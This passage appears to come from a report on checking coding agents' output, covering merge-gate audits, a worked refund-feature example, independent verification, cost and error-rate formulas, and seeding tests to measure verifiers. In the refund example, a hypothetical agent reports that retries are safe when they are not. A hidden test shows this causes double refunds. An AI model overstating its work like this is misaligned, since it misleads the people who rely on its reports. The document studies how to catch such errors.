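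With these records, the team can check the gate itself. For each merge, Manji's procedure asks two questions:

- Did someone other than the author approve the exact final commit before the merge?
- Did the required test run on that commit start, finish and pass before the merge?

The procedure found four merges that a script had wrongly recorded as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a combined status for the whole pull request instead of the result of the required check. Checking 786 pull requests with the procedure takes about a thousand read-only queries, so a team could run it every week.

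### A refund feature from request to merge

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a way to refund one item from an order, including its tax. Before the agent starts, a tester works through an example with the owner. A customer bought a $10 book and a $20 lamp and paid $34.50 including tax. Refunding the lamp should return $24.00, and refunding the book should return $10.50. Staff must not be able to refund the same item twice. If the connection to the payment company fails halfway through a refund, the customer must still get the money exactly once. The tester also asks whether to refund delivery charges. The owner says no, and the tester adds that to the request.

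Suppose a coding agent writes a refund feature, submits a commit and reports, "Refunds are complete. Retries are safe, and all 412 tests pass." In the lifecycle that Jarmak recommends, this report can only move the work to "ready for verification". Marking the work complete requires evidence from a source other than the agent.

The service takes the commit from the pull request and runs the 412 tests, which pass. The report auditor then looks for evidence that retries are safe. It finds that the agent tested retries only against a simulated payment company that always replied, so it marks the claim as unsupported.

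A hidden test checks whether retries are safe. It uses a stand-in for the payment service that pays the refund but never sends its reply. The agent's code assumes that the request failed and sends a new one, so the customer receives $48 for a $24 lamp. The claim that retries are safe was false, although all 412 tests did pass.

The service tells the agent that a refund must happen only once, even if the reply is lost, but doesn't reveal the test. The service also sends the same verdict to the person who will decide whether to accept the work. Still in its original conversation, the agent gives each refund a permanent identifier and reuses it for retries so the payment company can recognise the repeat. The agent then submits a second commit, and every check starts again.

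| Check | First commit | Second commit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean re-run | Pass | Pass |
| Hidden tests | Fail: the customer gets two refunds | Not established, then pass |
| Report audit | One unsupported claim | Nothing flagged |
| AI code review | Not run | One objection, which the service could not reproduce |
| Human approval | Not requested | Approved |

The hidden tests can't finish at first because the payment company's test system is down. The service waits and reruns them on the same commit, without asking the agent to change anything. The AI reviewer objects that refunds on discounted items come out a cent too low and gives an example. The service runs the example and gets the right amount, so it records the objection but doesn't block the merge.

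*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition (2026)* distinguishes when evidence may count towards a step from when that step may go ahead. Here the service decides the first, and a person decides the second. The code owner for payments makes a few refunds in a test copy of the shop and approves the second commit. If another developer's change reaches the main version first, the service tests the two changes together before merging.

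### An independent organisation

In the third design, an outside organisation decides what to examine, and someone outside the delivery team sets its budget before the project starts. For the software in a drug pump, a separate service is not enough if the delivery manager can shorten the checks when a release is late.

The outside verifiers derive their criteria from the need the system is meant to meet, as well as from the request. For a bank's refund system, they would read consumer law and the contracts with payment companies. They send their findings to the developers and the release authority at the same time.

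Developers can still merge code while they build the product, because checking every commit this thoroughly would be too slow. But the authority, such as a safety board, releases only a version that the verifiers have examined. Its record lists whatever they left out, so that later readers don't assume they checked everything. The Shuttle's verifiers, for example, never had the resources to check everything.

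AI verifiers might reduce the direct cost of verification below the 10% to 18% of development cost estimated for traditional IV&V, but people still have to study the risks and take responsibility for the decision to release.

### How much wrong work gets through

The formula for the wrong share of accepted work uses the error rate p, the catch rate and the false rejection rate f. With the catch rate written as s, because c will stand for a cost, it is

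p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Check | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Accepted work that is wrong, if p = 25% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| Weak reviewer | 15% | 5% | 23% | 4.5% |
| Strong check | 90% | 2% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The weak reviewer resembles the lenient AI models that Cuadron and Gupta tested. With p at 25%, it barely improves the accepted work. A team that switched to an agent with a 5% error rate and checked nothing would accept almost as little wrong work as a team that kept the original agent and added the strong check.

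The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Before the check, the odds that a submission is wrong are p to 1 − p. The check multiplies those odds by

(1 − s) / (1 − f).

For the strong check the multiplier is about 0.10, and for the weak reviewer it is 0.89.

A check's false rejection rate is a poor guide to its value, as two strict reviewers show. Zhou planted 65 defects in a toolkit for analysing X-ray data from space. Automatic checks let 47 through. An AI reviewer then stopped 46 of those, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes (58%). GPT-6 Astra also rejected 58% of correct code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but its multiplier was 0.97, compared with about 0.05 for Zhou's reviewer. Most of that difference is probably due to Zhou's defects being planted. Many of the 40 false rejections were also useful, because the reviewer had found real weaknesses in the tests.

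### When a check is worth buying

A check pays for itself if

p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·r.

L is the extra cost of finding an error later instead of now, c is the cost of checking one submission, and r is the cost of a false rejection. The left side is the average saving per submission, because the check catches an error in a share p·s of submissions. The right side is the cost of the check plus the average cost of investigating correct work that it rejected.

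NASA's *ROI Example* gives a hypothetical case in which a release has 25 bugs left after the developers' own testing. Each costs $1,000 to fix if a tester finds it and $10,000 once the software is in operation, so L is $9,000. Independent testers find 15 of the 25, which saves $135,000. Independent testing is worthwhile if it costs less than that, including the time spent on false alarms.

Human time is usually the largest cost of verifying a coding agent's work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, or about $65 an hour before benefits and overheads. Machine time is far cheaper. Toolradar, a price comparison site, gives GitHub's rate for a small Linux machine in August 2026 as $0.006 a minute, so a 15-minute clean re-run costs 9 cents. The same run on the most expensive Mac in GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* costs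 $1.53.

Prices for AI review vary widely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* advertises a service in which a team of agents examines each change for an average of $15 to $25. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, single-model reviews of small changes cost about 12 cents each.

Suppose a developer spends half an hour on the criteria for the refund feature ($33) and a quarter of an hour on the approval ($16). A $20 AI review and three 15-minute test runs bring the total to about $69. The table compares this with putting a spelling correction through the same pipeline. The error rates and times are again illustrative.

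| | Refund feature | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that are wrong (p) | 25% | 2% |
| Catch rate (s) and false rejection rate (f) | 90% and 2% | 90% and 2% |
| Extra cost of a late error (L) | $523, a day's work | $16, a quarter of an hour |
| Cost of the check (c) | $69 | $69 |
| Cost of a false rejection (r) | $33 | $33 |
| **Average saving** | **$118** | **$0.29** |
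| **Average cost** | **$70** | **$70** |

The pipeline is worth its cost for the refund feature but clearly not for the spelling correction, where even a perfect check would save only 33 cents per submission. The 9-cent clean re-run could still be worthwhile there.

The result for the refund feature depends heavily on p. If only 5% of such submissions were wrong, the average saving would fall to $24, and the pipeline would be worth its cost only if a late error cost more than about $1,550. An error that refunded 65 lamps twice would cost that much in duplicate refunds alone.

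L also includes the cost of later requests that fail because they build on the error. A team can lower L by making errors easier to contain, for example by releasing a feature to a few customers first.

When a team adds another check, p and s should describe only the errors that the existing checks miss. After the strong check, 3.3% of accepted work is wrong. If the weak reviewer caught 15% of those remaining errors, it would save about $2.60 per submission. That would justify a 12-cent review, which costs about $1.70 including false rejections, but not a $20 one. Even this estimate is optimistic, because reviewers often miss the same errors as the checks before them.

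The rule is a poor guide for software that could kill someone. The choice should instead depend on the size of the possible loss, as it did for the Shuttle's verifiers.

### Measuring the verifier

A team can estimate s by seeding, which means slipping known-wrong work into the verifier's queue and counting how much it rejects. If it rejects 40 of 50 wrong submissions, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, where n is the number of submissions, x is the share rejected and z is 1.96:

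[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This uncertainty affects how much of the accepted work is wrong. With p at 25% and f at 2%, a catch rate of 89% leaves 3.6% of accepted work wrong, and a catch rate of 67% leaves 10%. Seeding 200 submissions and catching 160 would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%.

The team also has to seed correct work to estimate f. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a set of 30 pull requests, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. Five would be too few to measure false rejections, since a verifier could accept all five and still have a false rejection rate of up to 43%. The paper's method for the defects is worth copying, though, because it settles in advance what the verifier should find. Before opening each pull request, the researchers wrote a rule that detects only the planted defect, then confirmed that it found the defect in the changed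 code and not in the original.

A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer gives the right reason. In Zhou's experiment, an AI model read the reason for each of the reviewer's 46 rejections and judged that 44 named the planted defect. Zhou also disabled one check at a time. Without the AI reviewer, 46 of the 65 defects got through. Without either the scan for invented data or the toolkit's own tests, none did, because the reviewer caught whatever the disabled check would have stopped. In both of those runs, the reviewer also rejected the one defect it had let through in the full run. Because its verdict on identical code can change, a team should test some seeded submissions more than once.

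The choice of seeds can change the result more than the choice of verifier. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* replays real bugs from past projects. The best review agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those they found afterwards. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest review agents detected only about a third of known defects. A team should therefore take most of its seeds from its own agents' past mistakes, particularly those that got through an earlier check. It should run the seeds on a copy of the project so that any the verifier misses can't reach customers.

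### Delay, duplicated effort and false confidence

Verification slows down individual changes. After Bashi tightened its rules, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, although the team changed several other things in the same weeks. The problem grows with the number of changes. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, the number of jobs on its test servers grew 25-fold in six months.

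Most of the delay comes from waiting for people. Anthropic's multi-agent review takes only about 20 minutes on average. At Vercel, low-risk changes that skipped human review merged in a median of half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for those that people reviewed. People also got to large high-risk changes sooner, after 9 hours instead of 24.7. A team that sends every change through the middle design will lose these time savings. To save machine time, the team can run only the tests that a change could affect, as Anthropic does, and run the full set before release.

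The second objection is that independent verifiers repeat work the developers have done. Raffo, Nayak and colleagues simulated a NASA project in which verifiers traced requirements through the software (*Using Software Process Simulation to Assess the Impact of IV&V Activities*).

| When the verifiers did the tracing | Change in total effort | Change in remaining defects |
|---|---|---|
| During final validation | +2.6% | −8.8% |
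| After coding | −3.5% | −8.9% |
| After design | −5.3% | −7.7% |
| After the requirements | −5.6% | −4.7% |

Early checking saved effort because it avoided more rework than it created, but removed fewer defects because many did not exist yet. These results come from a model, and Page's real projects took much more effort with verifiers than without them. Still, the model's results support writing the acceptance criteria before the agent starts.

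Some duplication is wasteful. Both of Bashi's engineers told Manji that their reviews were useful when the reviews tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. Reviews that only confirmed the automatic tests' results added little. A team can drop a check if seeding shows that it catches nothing the others miss, unless it is cheap enough that running it first saves money.

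False confidence is harder to prevent, because a weak process can leave the same records as a strong one. An auditor reading Bashi's history would have seen 71 approvals by the technical lead. Real human approval can fail too. During Vercel's trial, a person reviewed and approved a change that the classifier had marked as high risk. The change caused an incident that forced the company to roll back its software.

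High volume makes the label "approved" even less informative. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that AI produces about 80% of Anthropic's merged code, while human engineers are responsible for the final approval. With over 30,000 merges a day, that approval probably doesn't mean that someone read every line.

Even a strong check lets through more errors in total as the number of changes grows. The software company Honeycomb roughly doubled its rate of merging code with AI. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports 53 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, up from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024. The company attributes the rise mainly to the number of changes and now focuses on making each failure easy to contain.

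A pipeline should therefore report what was checked and what wasn't, never just "verified". For the refund feature, the person accepting the work should see that the hidden tests passed on the second commit, that the code owner tried three refunds by hand, and that nobody tested gift cards.
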